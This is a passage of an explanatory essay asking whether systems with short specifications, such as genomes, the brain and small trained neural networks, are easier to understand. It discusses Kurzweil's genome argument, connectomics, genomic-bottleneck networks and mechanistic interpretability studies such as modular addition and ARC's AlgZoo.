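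Real molecules follow a similar pattern. Among 34,287 protein complexes, those that need few kinds of contact between their parts are by far the most common. RNA molecules of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. The frequency of each is close to what random sequences would give. The researchers also varied the 156 numbers in a model of cell division in yeast, and the natural pattern of activity was both the simplest they found and the most likely.

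The evidence is much thinner for whole animals. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias toward simplicity to be weak for traits that many genes influence, and they leave open how it changes when development has great logical depth, meaning a long running time. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution. But it warns that clear evidence will be harder to get from real development than from molecules.

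The systems biologist Uri Alon has made a related argument about gene circuits. In 2002 his group compared the gene network of *E. coli* with random networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The real network contained 40 copies of a pattern called the feed-forward loop, in which gene X activates genes Y and Z, and Y also activates Z. The random networks contained about 7 on average. Alon calls such recurring patterns network motifs. He argues that evolution, like an engineer, builds circuits from a few reusable parts, which gives biologists a chance of understanding them.

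Suppose that Z in this loop needs both X and Y. When X appears, Y reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−α*t*) of its final level after time *t*, where α is the rate at which the cell loses Y. If Z needs half the final level of Y, it switches on after a delay of (ln 2)/α, so a signal that ends sooner has no effect on Z. But when X disappears, Z switches off immediately. Alon's group later measured such a delay in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose.

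### Whether regular systems are readable

Regularity often makes a system easier to study. Most of the worm's neurons come in left and right pairs with similar wiring and activity, so what a researcher learns about one neuron is a good first guess about the other. Randi and colleagues found that the neurons in such a pair were eight times as likely to affect each other as two neurons chosen at random.

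A familiar pattern can still behave in several ways. Each of the three connections in a feed-forward loop can activate or suppress, which gives eight versions. If Y suppresses Z, for instance, Z can rise briefly and then fall. Two loops of the same version can also behave differently, depending on how much of each protein the next gene needs. Someone who finds a feed-forward loop in a diagram therefore knows which behaviours are possible, but still has to test which one occurs.

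The worm's wiring is a larger example. Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016), in *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, found that two neurons are more likely to be connected if they have many neighbours in common. They grouped the neurons accordingly and got a simple modular diagram that they call intuitive to understand. In their simulations of the wiring, some groups amplified signals or worked as a short-term memory, while groups of motor neurons synchronised one another. But the wiring poorly predicted the signals that Randi and colleagues measured, so the diagram may be easy to read and still leave out much of what the neurons do.

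A system can be regular by a mathematical measure without looking regular to a person. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Ricardo Azevedo and others showing that the sequences of cell divisions in animals have shorter descriptions than expected by chance. Yet when Sulston and his colleagues completed the record of the worm's cell divisions, they saw little obvious pattern in how a cell's ancestry relates to what it becomes. Most neurons come from the same part of the early embryo as the skin, but some come from the part that mainly makes muscle, and a few are the sisters of muscle cells.

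Jane Street's hand-built network was even more regular, but Alex couldn't say what its repeating blocks were for until he recognised MD5. Repetition leaves fewer different parts to work out, but it doesn't make each part easier to understand.

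## The human genome and the brain

Ray Kurzweil argued that the human brain is simpler than it looks, citing the short genome and repeated parts. The genome has about three billion pairs of letters, which he put at 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the redundancy leaves about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted those 25 million bytes into about a million lines of code.

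After Kurzweil presented this in a talk in 2010, a press report suggested that he wanted to work out the brain's design from DNA. The biologist PZ Myers attacked that plan. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed it, and Myers quotes the reply in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil had used the genome as one of several arguments against the view that an artificial system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He expected people to learn the brain's basic principles within two decades by studying brains. His only claim about the genome was that it sets an upper limit on how much information a brain contains before interacting with its environment.

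Kurzweil's figure varied from 12 million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) to 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and a range of 30 to 100 million elsewhere. In the Edge essay he also estimated that data on the brain's connections would take up a million times as much space as the information in the genome. He explained that the genome sets up processes that start out random and then organise themselves, partly in response to what a person encounters. So he didn't claim that the contents of an adult brain would fit into 50 million bytes.

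### How much of the genome matters

Kurzweil described the 50 million bytes as the result of lossless compression, which keeps every letter recoverable. He pointed to the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. But mutations have made the copies differ, and a lossless compressor has to record the differences. Specialised programs shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. Getting it down to 50 million bytes requires assuming that most of the letters don't matter.

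Biologists can test that assumption by looking for purifying selection. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so sequences where mutations do harm change less over evolution. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* identifies stretches where few letters have been inserted or deleted. Distantly related species share less of this constrained sequence than close relatives do, and extrapolating to zero distance gives a total of 253 million letters for humans today, with a margin of error from 220 to 286 million.

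*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports that studies of this type estimate the functional share of the genome at between 3 and 15 per cent. ENCODE, a large project to map activity in the genome, estimated 80 per cent. *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* reports that ENCODE counted any stretch with biochemical activity, such as one that a protein attaches to. A protein can attach to DNA without affecting the animal, so the lower figures are the better guide to how much of the specification matters.

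| What counts | Share of the genome | Size at two bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that code for protein | about 1% | 8 million bytes |
| Letters under selection, lowest estimate | 3% | 23 million bytes |
| Letters under selection, from insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 63 million bytes |
| Letters under selection, highest estimate | 15% | 116 million bytes |
| Letters with biochemical activity | 80% | 620 million bytes |
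| All letters | 100% | 775 million bytes |

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes are therefore reasonable, though not for the reason he gave. Assigning half of them to the brain is more arbitrary. Many genes work in both the brain and other organs, so nobody can divide the genome into a part for the brain and a part for the rest of the body.

Comparisons between species also show that the raw length of a genome is a poor measure of how hard an organism is to understand. The lungfish genome is 40 to 60 times as long as the human one, depending on the estimate, and the genomes of flowering plants differ in length by a factor of a thousand. Biologists call this mismatch between genome size and apparent complexity the C-value paradox. Much of the mismatch arises because some sequences copy themselves around the genome and accumulate without doing anything for the organism.

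### The replies to Kurzweil

Myers mainly replies that a genome only starts a process and that many later interactions add information, so the genome's length can't limit the complexity of what develops from it. Whether this refutes Kurzweil depends on where the added information comes from. If molecules and cells interact only with one another, by fixed rules, they add no information in Kolmogorov's sense, however many steps they take. Light falling on the retina and random collisions between molecules do add information, but it counts toward *d*, the outside information. Myers doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of interaction. He is right that the result may be hard to work out, because the genome's length sets no general limit on that difficulty.

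Myers also compares the genome to a processor, arguing that the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not limit the complexity of all the operating systems and games that run on it. Software is outside information too, so the comparison suits an adult brain, which contains a language, skills and decades of memories. It does not address Kurzweil's claim about the brain's innate design, because a chip's design does limit what the chip contains before any software is installed. The comparison is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's hopes of understanding the brain. Someone who knew the innate design completely might still be unable to explain how an adult reads, if reading depends mostly on learned information.

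The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), objects that a brain "prior to" its environment doesn't exist. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, the motor system needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. A developing brain's environment also includes the rest of the body. This is the most damaging of the replies, because Kurzweil wanted to measure the brain before its environment had acted on it, and there is no such moment. Only the conditional bound still holds, and it takes as given a complete record of everything that came in from outside, including chance events.

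Kurzweil could answer that most of this record is interchangeable. Children see very different things as they grow up, yet nearly all develop normal vision. The visual cortex seems to need ordinary images but no particular ones, so an explanation of how it works could leave out most of what any one child saw. This answer is less convincing for language or memory, where much of what needs explaining is the particular input.

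Kurzweil's argument from repetition has a similar problem. He wrote that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers responded that pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a general shape but are each unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. Novella added that each copy of a module has its own meaningful connections to other regions. He partly agreed with Kurzweil about the primary visual cortex, where the neurons form a grid that matches the field of view. Researchers have made the most progress there, but they have found no such map for abstract thought.

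If the differences between neurons are accidents of growth, and the brain would work just as well with different ones, nobody has to understand them one by one. But if the differences come from experience, they store what the person has learned. We can't tell from the length of the genome how many differences are of each kind.

### The cell that reads the genome

Kurzweil's million lines of code include the genome but not the simulated cell that would have to read it, a gap that none of these replies mentions. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that a genome doesn't have to encode how proteins fold, how cells stick together or how tension shapes a membrane, because these follow from physics and chemistry. The laws of physics are short, so they might add few bytes, but growing a simulated brain from them would take an impractical amount of computation. A faster simulator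 would need measured reaction speeds and many approximations, as the model of syn3A does, and each would make the program longer.

The fertilised egg contributes proteins, RNA and a packaging around the DNA that leaves some genes accessible and blocks others. Supporters of Developmental Systems Theory, a school of thought in biology, conclude that the genome is only one of several inherited resources and has no special status. Mitchell and Cheney reply that the genomes of the previous generation directed the production of these proteins and this packaging. If so, the egg adds much less independent information than its contents suggest. But the mother also grew from an egg, as did her own mother, and nobody knows how many bits this unbroken line of cells adds beyond what the genomes contain.

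In *Complexity of Intelligence*, the blogger ewjordan (2010) accepts that a simulation of the brain would probably need more than 50 million bytes, but argues that some program of 50 million bytes should be able to do roughly what a brain does, even if it works differently. ewjordan reasons that the length needed for a task depends on how rare the successful programs are. DNA is well suited to making proteins, but there is no obvious reason why it should be better suited than computer code to producing intelligence.

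That is plausible, but nobody has measured how rare intelligent programs are in either language. Cells also provide neurons that can learn, and a programmer would have to write a substitute. Even if ewjordan is right, the argument gives no way of finding an intelligent program among the 2^(400 million) possible programs of 50 million bytes. A program that worked might also explain nothing about the brain.

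### Listing the brain's connections

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, and roughly 10^14 connections. It takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits, to name one neuron. A list with the target of every connection would therefore take up

10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or about 450 terabytes.

That is nearly 600,000 times the size of the whole genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made almost the same calculation, with rounder numbers, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019).

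A more efficient list could save space by ignoring the order of each neuron's targets and by using the fact that neurons connect mostly to others nearby. But even if each neuron's 1,200 or so targets were all among the nearest 100,000 neurons, the most efficient list would still take up about 100 terabytes. The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections, although the worm's genome has ample room to list the worm's. Human wiring must come from some mixture of general rules, chance and learning.

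People have drawn opposite conclusions from this mismatch. *Lost in translation* compares about 10^14 bits for the brain with 6 billion for the genome, and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, in their contribution to *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), conclude that the brain is far simpler than it looks. They cite Chaitin's work for the principle that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that define it. Because the genome provides only about a gigabyte of information, they think the wiring "may be more easily grasped than currently believed".

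Neither conclusion follows from the numbers. The first fails because the length of a list of connections doesn't measure the complexity of the wiring. A short rule could produce the same 10^14 connections in everyone, just as the pi program prints the same digits on every computer. Douglas and Martin mention data in their principle but count only the DNA, which leaves out chance and experience. They also assume that wiring with a short description would be easy to understand.

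Experience is unlikely to supply all the missing information. It would have to add about 6 million bits to the brain's wiring every second to reach 450 terabytes by the age of 20. Random events in growing cells could supply far more than that, so much of the detail in a complete list might be accidental.

A rule can describe a network in far less space than a list of its connections. Zador's simplest example is the rule that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which specifies a grid of any size. Another is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. Both rules fit in a sentence, but a reader can tell what the wiring will look like only from the first.

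*Constructive connectomics* proposes a rule based on the family tree of the brain's cells. Closely related cells have similar gene activity and tend to end up near one another, so gene activity changes gradually from place to place. A growing axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends signals, can follow these gradients to its destination, so the genome doesn't have to record that destination separately.

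To discover the real rules, researchers need maps of real wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) maps about one cubic millimetre of tissue from a single mouse. The researchers cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph. The images take up 2 petabytes and show more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Naming one of 200,000 cells takes about 18 bits, so a list of each connection's target cell would take up 1.1 gigabytes, more than the human genome. The human brain has about 200,000 times as many connections as this sample. In February 2026, a cubic millimetre was still the upper limit for maps at this resolution, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*.

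Before dissecting the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. By combining the two kinds of data, the researchers confirmed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across layers and visual areas. Regularities like this support Douglas and Martin's view that looking for rules is worthwhile, but this one is only a tendency and is far from enough to reconstruct the map.

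### Generating a large network from a small one

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit that the genome's size puts on how much information about the brain one generation can pass to the next. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species later dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The instructions for such abilities have to fit in the genome. Zador suggests that this limit is an advantage, because a small genome can record only rules that are useful in many situations. As evidence that the human genome could have been much longer, he cites the lungfish, whose genome is many times the length of ours.

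The evidence from the lungfish is weak. More than 90 per cent of the human genome does not seem to be under selection for its exact sequence, so the genome already has room for many more instructions. If something limits the number of instructions, it is probably not the length of the DNA.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea in artificial networks. They used a small network, representing the genome, to generate the weights of a large one, representing the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole large network. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers, and the small one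 had 1,973.

The researchers trained the two networks in alternation:

1. They trained the large network briefly on 10,000 images of digits.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it could.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's approximation and started again.

After 500 rounds, they measured how well the large network performed with generated weights and no further training.

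| Task | Large network's size relative to the small one | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy in each case, and accuracy on the digits fell to that level when the researchers shuffled the generated weights. The small network had therefore captured more than the general spread of the weights. In the video game BeamRider, a generated network played almost as well as a trained one even at a ratio of about 3,500, which is still far short of the 600,000 for the human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should allow larger ratios, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

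The generated networks started out better than networks with random starting weights, but then improved along the same curve. Whether the compressed knowledge helped depended on the new task. Weights for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories. But when the researchers transferred only the first layer of the photograph network to reading house numbers, the generated weights reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed weights.

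Compression also changed the networks' solutions. With ordinary training, a simulated cheetah rewarded for running fast often tumbled on its head or slid on its back. Compressed networks made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes the compression as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting accidental details.

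There is one hint that the compressed networks might be easier to interpret. When Shuvaev and colleagues reduced the weights for the digits to a few typical patterns, the generated network's patterns resembled Gabor filters, striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle. The ordinary network's patterns looked more like templates for individual digits. Neuroscientists know Gabor filters well from the visual cortex. The researchers noted the resemblance but didn't test whether anyone could explain the generated network more easily.

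Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, measured how regular a large network's weights are when a small network generates them. The large network is a chain of identical modules that has to remember a sequence of binary digits, and in one task it reports whether the last few digits contain an odd number of 1s. The small network generates the connections from each module to the next. These connections were very similar along the chain, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when the connections were trained directly. A handful of basic patterns were enough to rebuild the generated connections fairly accurately, while the directly trained ones needed more than 20. The generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their weights, especially when the modules were small.

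This is the kind of regularity that a short specification ought to produce, and it may well help someone trying to reverse-engineer the network. But Hamidi and colleagues leave the mechanistic interpretation of their networks to future work. The small network is a much shorter description of the large one, but it doesn't provide an explanation either, because it consists of trained weights whose meaning is no more obvious.

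### Growth and the form of the instructions

The small network in these experiments can calculate any connection directly, without calculating the others first. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that a real genome doesn't work like that. *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (TechTalks, 2021) quotes his description of growth, in which active parts of the genome make products that change which parts become active at the next step, and a given step may be possible only once. In his account, the genome contains the information needed for the brain, but the only way to get from the genome to the brain is to run the whole process.

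A short genome can specify a great deal of innate structure, and a complete list of that structure would be much longer than the genome. Hiesinger is therefore right to reject the argument, made by some AI researchers, that a gigabyte of DNA is too little to matter and so the brain must learn almost everything. But his reason is that a gigabyte can produce far more information through growth, which is false in Kolmogorov's sense unless information is added from outside.

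The claim that there are no shortcuts is a version of computational irreducibility applied to the brain. Hiesinger supports it with cellular automata such as Rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can. This shows that no shortcut works for every starting pattern of Rule 110, but not that brain development lacks shortcuts. Petkova and colleagues predicted the positions of stripes in the fly embryo without simulating the genes that produce them, though one shortcut for an early stage doesn't prove that others exist for the wiring of a brain.

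Hiesinger's claim is mainly about building a brain. He told TechTalks that growth is the only known way to get the information that makes human brains human into a network. Language models have since acquired many human abilities without a growth phase, although he was talking about a specifically human type of intelligence. Someone who wants to understand an existing brain can study it without repeating its growth, just as Alex could study Jane Street's network without rebuilding it.

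Mitchell and Cheney are more concerned with the form of the instructions. They compare the genome to the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to produce new examples of, say, pictures of horses. The network's encoder compresses each picture into a small set of numbers that describe ranges of values. Its decoder draws values from those ranges and turns them into a picture that is recognisably a horse but not a copy of any horse in the training data. Mitchell and Cheney reject the comparison with a blueprint, in which each part of the plan matches a part of the building. They also find "program" misleading, because it suggests explicit steps that someone could read in order.

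In this comparison, evolution is the encoder and development is the decoder. Natural selection has stored in the genome the information needed to make a viable animal, and each embryo decodes it with some random variation. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge important differences. An embryo has to build its decoder as it grows, and each new type of cell uses the same DNA differently.

If they are right, the argument from a short specification has a further weakness, because it assumes that the instructions are easier to understand than the product. In a compressed layer, a single number usually has no meaning by itself, because each number affects many features and each feature depends on many numbers. Genomes are similar, in that most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects and most variants influence several traits. Compression can make the instructions even harder to understand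 by removing redundancy that could help a reader interpret them.

The same comparison offers some hope for changing a system deliberately. In some image generators, people have found combinations of the compressed numbers that alter one feature of a face, such as age or glasses, without changing the rest. Breeders do something similar when they select for one trait, because they favour a combination of variants whose other effects largely cancel out. Mitchell and Cheney expect such separable combinations to evolve where different features of the environment vary independently. They leave open which physical elements of the genome correspond to the compressed numbers, and how much of development happens through physics without detailed genetic control.

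## Small neural networks trained on simple tasks

Small neural networks allow a much cleaner test of the argument from a short specification than a brain, which draws on too much outside information. The task can be stated in a sentence, the training code takes about a page, and that code can generate its own examples from a short random seed. The trained weights contain little information, and the smallest networks take up less space than the code that trained them. Gradient descent chose the weights, so they contain no deliberate puzzle like the one Jane Street built into its hash network.

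### Addition modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 weights, or 900 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A table of all 12,769 answers would need only 11 kilobytes.

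The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on most of the others. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did its accuracy on unseen pairs rise to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By then the network was using the following method:

1. It places each input on several circles. For the input *a* it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and it does this for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
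2. It combines the two inputs with the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and adds up the results for the five circles.
4. It gives the answer with the highest total.

For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. A single circle would barely separate this answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 and a full turn is 113. But if the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

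The training code contains no circles or cosines. Nanda and colleagues found them in the trained weights by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. They then tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's outputs with the formula in step 3, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8.

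### Clocks and pizzas

This success suggested that researchers might find a familiar algorithm inside a network whenever the task was simple enough. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock, because it adds angles as one does when working out what time it will be in three hours. They attributed the multiplications in step 2 to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. However, they fixed these contributions in advance in some networks, and those networks seemed to use another method, which they called the Pizza.

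The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. In general the direction of the midpoint gives the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. The score for an answer *c* becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

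The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoints between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. In one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues reported that networks switched sharply between the methods as the width of the network or the strength of its attention changed.

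In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are different algorithms. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For each group of neurons that share a frequency, they plotted the neurons' inputs for every pair of numbers. In both networks the points filled a disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Still, Zhong and colleagues had measured clear differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to the two input numbers.

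McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe more abstractly what the networks have in common and compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. With *k* = 14 and modulus 113, the candidates are the right answer and others that differ from it by 8, 16 and so on. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in networks of several designs.

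Researchers were still revising the explanation of this network nearly three years after its publication. They did not doubt what the task was or that the network used waves, but they were unsure how it used the waves to perform the task.

Multiplication was hard for researchers to understand for a different reason. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime just as well, but the same Fourier transform showed them using every frequency, with no visible pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform. Modulo a prime, all numbers except 0 are powers of a single number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to exponents, the network again uses only a few frequencies. It therefore had a short description all along, but researchers needed the right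 mathematics to find it.

### AlgZoo and the meaning of full understanding

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest takes up less than 6 kilobytes at 32 bits per weight. ARC had spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC asks for more than a plausible account of the algorithm. It counts an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, a calculation of the network's accuracy that reasons from the weights and doesn't extrapolate from sample runs. One way to judge such an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A stricter way is surprise accounting, which counts two things in bits:

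- how surprising the results of the checks in the explanation were, where a check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit;
- how surprising the network's actual accuracy still is, given the explanation.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select it. For example, picking the best of about a thousand random networks amounts to 10 bits. If the total is higher, the explanation relies on more coincidence than training required, so it has probably missed a reason.

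### A network with ten weights

The smallest of the three networks that ARC works through has ten weights and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Its two neurons start at 0. Each time the network reads a number, it sets each neuron to a sum of fixed multiples of both neurons' old values and the new number, replacing any negative result with 0 (the ReLU function). After reading both numbers, it uses the two neurons to compute a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score.

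ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After it reads the second number, its two neurons hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the second position's score is the reverse, or 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

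The trained network does almost the same but less neatly. On a plane with one axis for each number, ReLU divides the possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. The other two wedges contain the line where *x*₀ = *x*₁, and there *a*₀ and *a*₁ have to be nearly equal. They match to about 1 part in 2^11, or 2,048, so the network errs only in two thin slivers next to the line. Together the slivers make up about 1 in 2π × 2^11, or 1 in 13,000, of all inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate.

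The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to 1 part in 2^11, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculated error rate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimization, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

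Checking every wedge in turn works only because there are so few. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a network with 32 weights and three inputs that is right 98.5 per cent of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though with less confidence.

### Where the analysis stopped

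The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Five of its neurons hold recognisable quantities, at least approximately. In the following table, every maximum counts 0 as one of the numbers.

| Neuron | What it holds after each number |
|---|---|
| 2 | The maximum so far, leaving out the latest number |
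| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum |
| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving the second-latest number out of the maximum |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving the third-latest number out of the maximum |

These quantities are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a direct copy of this design.

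Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC could not say how the errors add up, so it could not explain why the accuracy is 95.3 per cent and not, say, 80. ARC wrote that estimating the accuracy as well as random sampling does would be a major research breakthrough, and posed this as a challenge.

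Readers took up the challenge in the comments on the post. One found that the combined input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely fits a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. That reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this, and had not looked at ten of the neurons. Another, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". When Keane replaced all but the two largest numbers with 0, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any neuron greatly worsened its performance. Keane also found that the network's state moves along a spiral as it reads, and that the position on the spiral encodes where the second-largest number was. The encoding changes slightly depending on whether that number came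 before or after the largest.

ARC asked whether Keane could use the description to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing these patterns from the weights rather than just observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the network to a series of linear operations, but did not produce an accepted estimate in that discussion.

A less strict standard would count much more as solved. If understanding means predicting the network's output, anyone who knows the task can do it 95.3 per cent of the time by giving the right answer. If it means knowing an algorithm that a network of this type could use, ARC's hand-built version is enough. Nanda and colleagues tested whether they could replace parts of a network with a formula without harming it. The modular addition network passes that test, but nobody has such a formula for the whole 432-weight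 network.

ARC's standard is arguably too strict, since people understand plenty of machines without being able to calculate their failure rates from the blueprints. ARC wants such calculations because it worries about rare, dangerous behaviour that sampling would miss. The standard is also looser than ordinary understanding in one way, because a computer program could produce an excellent estimate that means nothing to a person. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

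### Shorter proofs and leftover noise

An earlier attempt to turn explanations into proofs had also run into the problem of accumulating errors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers examined one network and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Measurements confirmed the same mechanism in all 151 networks.

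They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The simplest runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The shortest proofs also rely on the account of how attention works.

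| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Use it with a cruder treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is right. Shorter proofs generally went with fewer unexplained dimensions, so more mechanistic understanding allowed shorter proofs. Where the explanation fitted a network more closely, proofs of the same length also gave better guarantees. Gross and colleagues call the evidence for these relationships preliminary.

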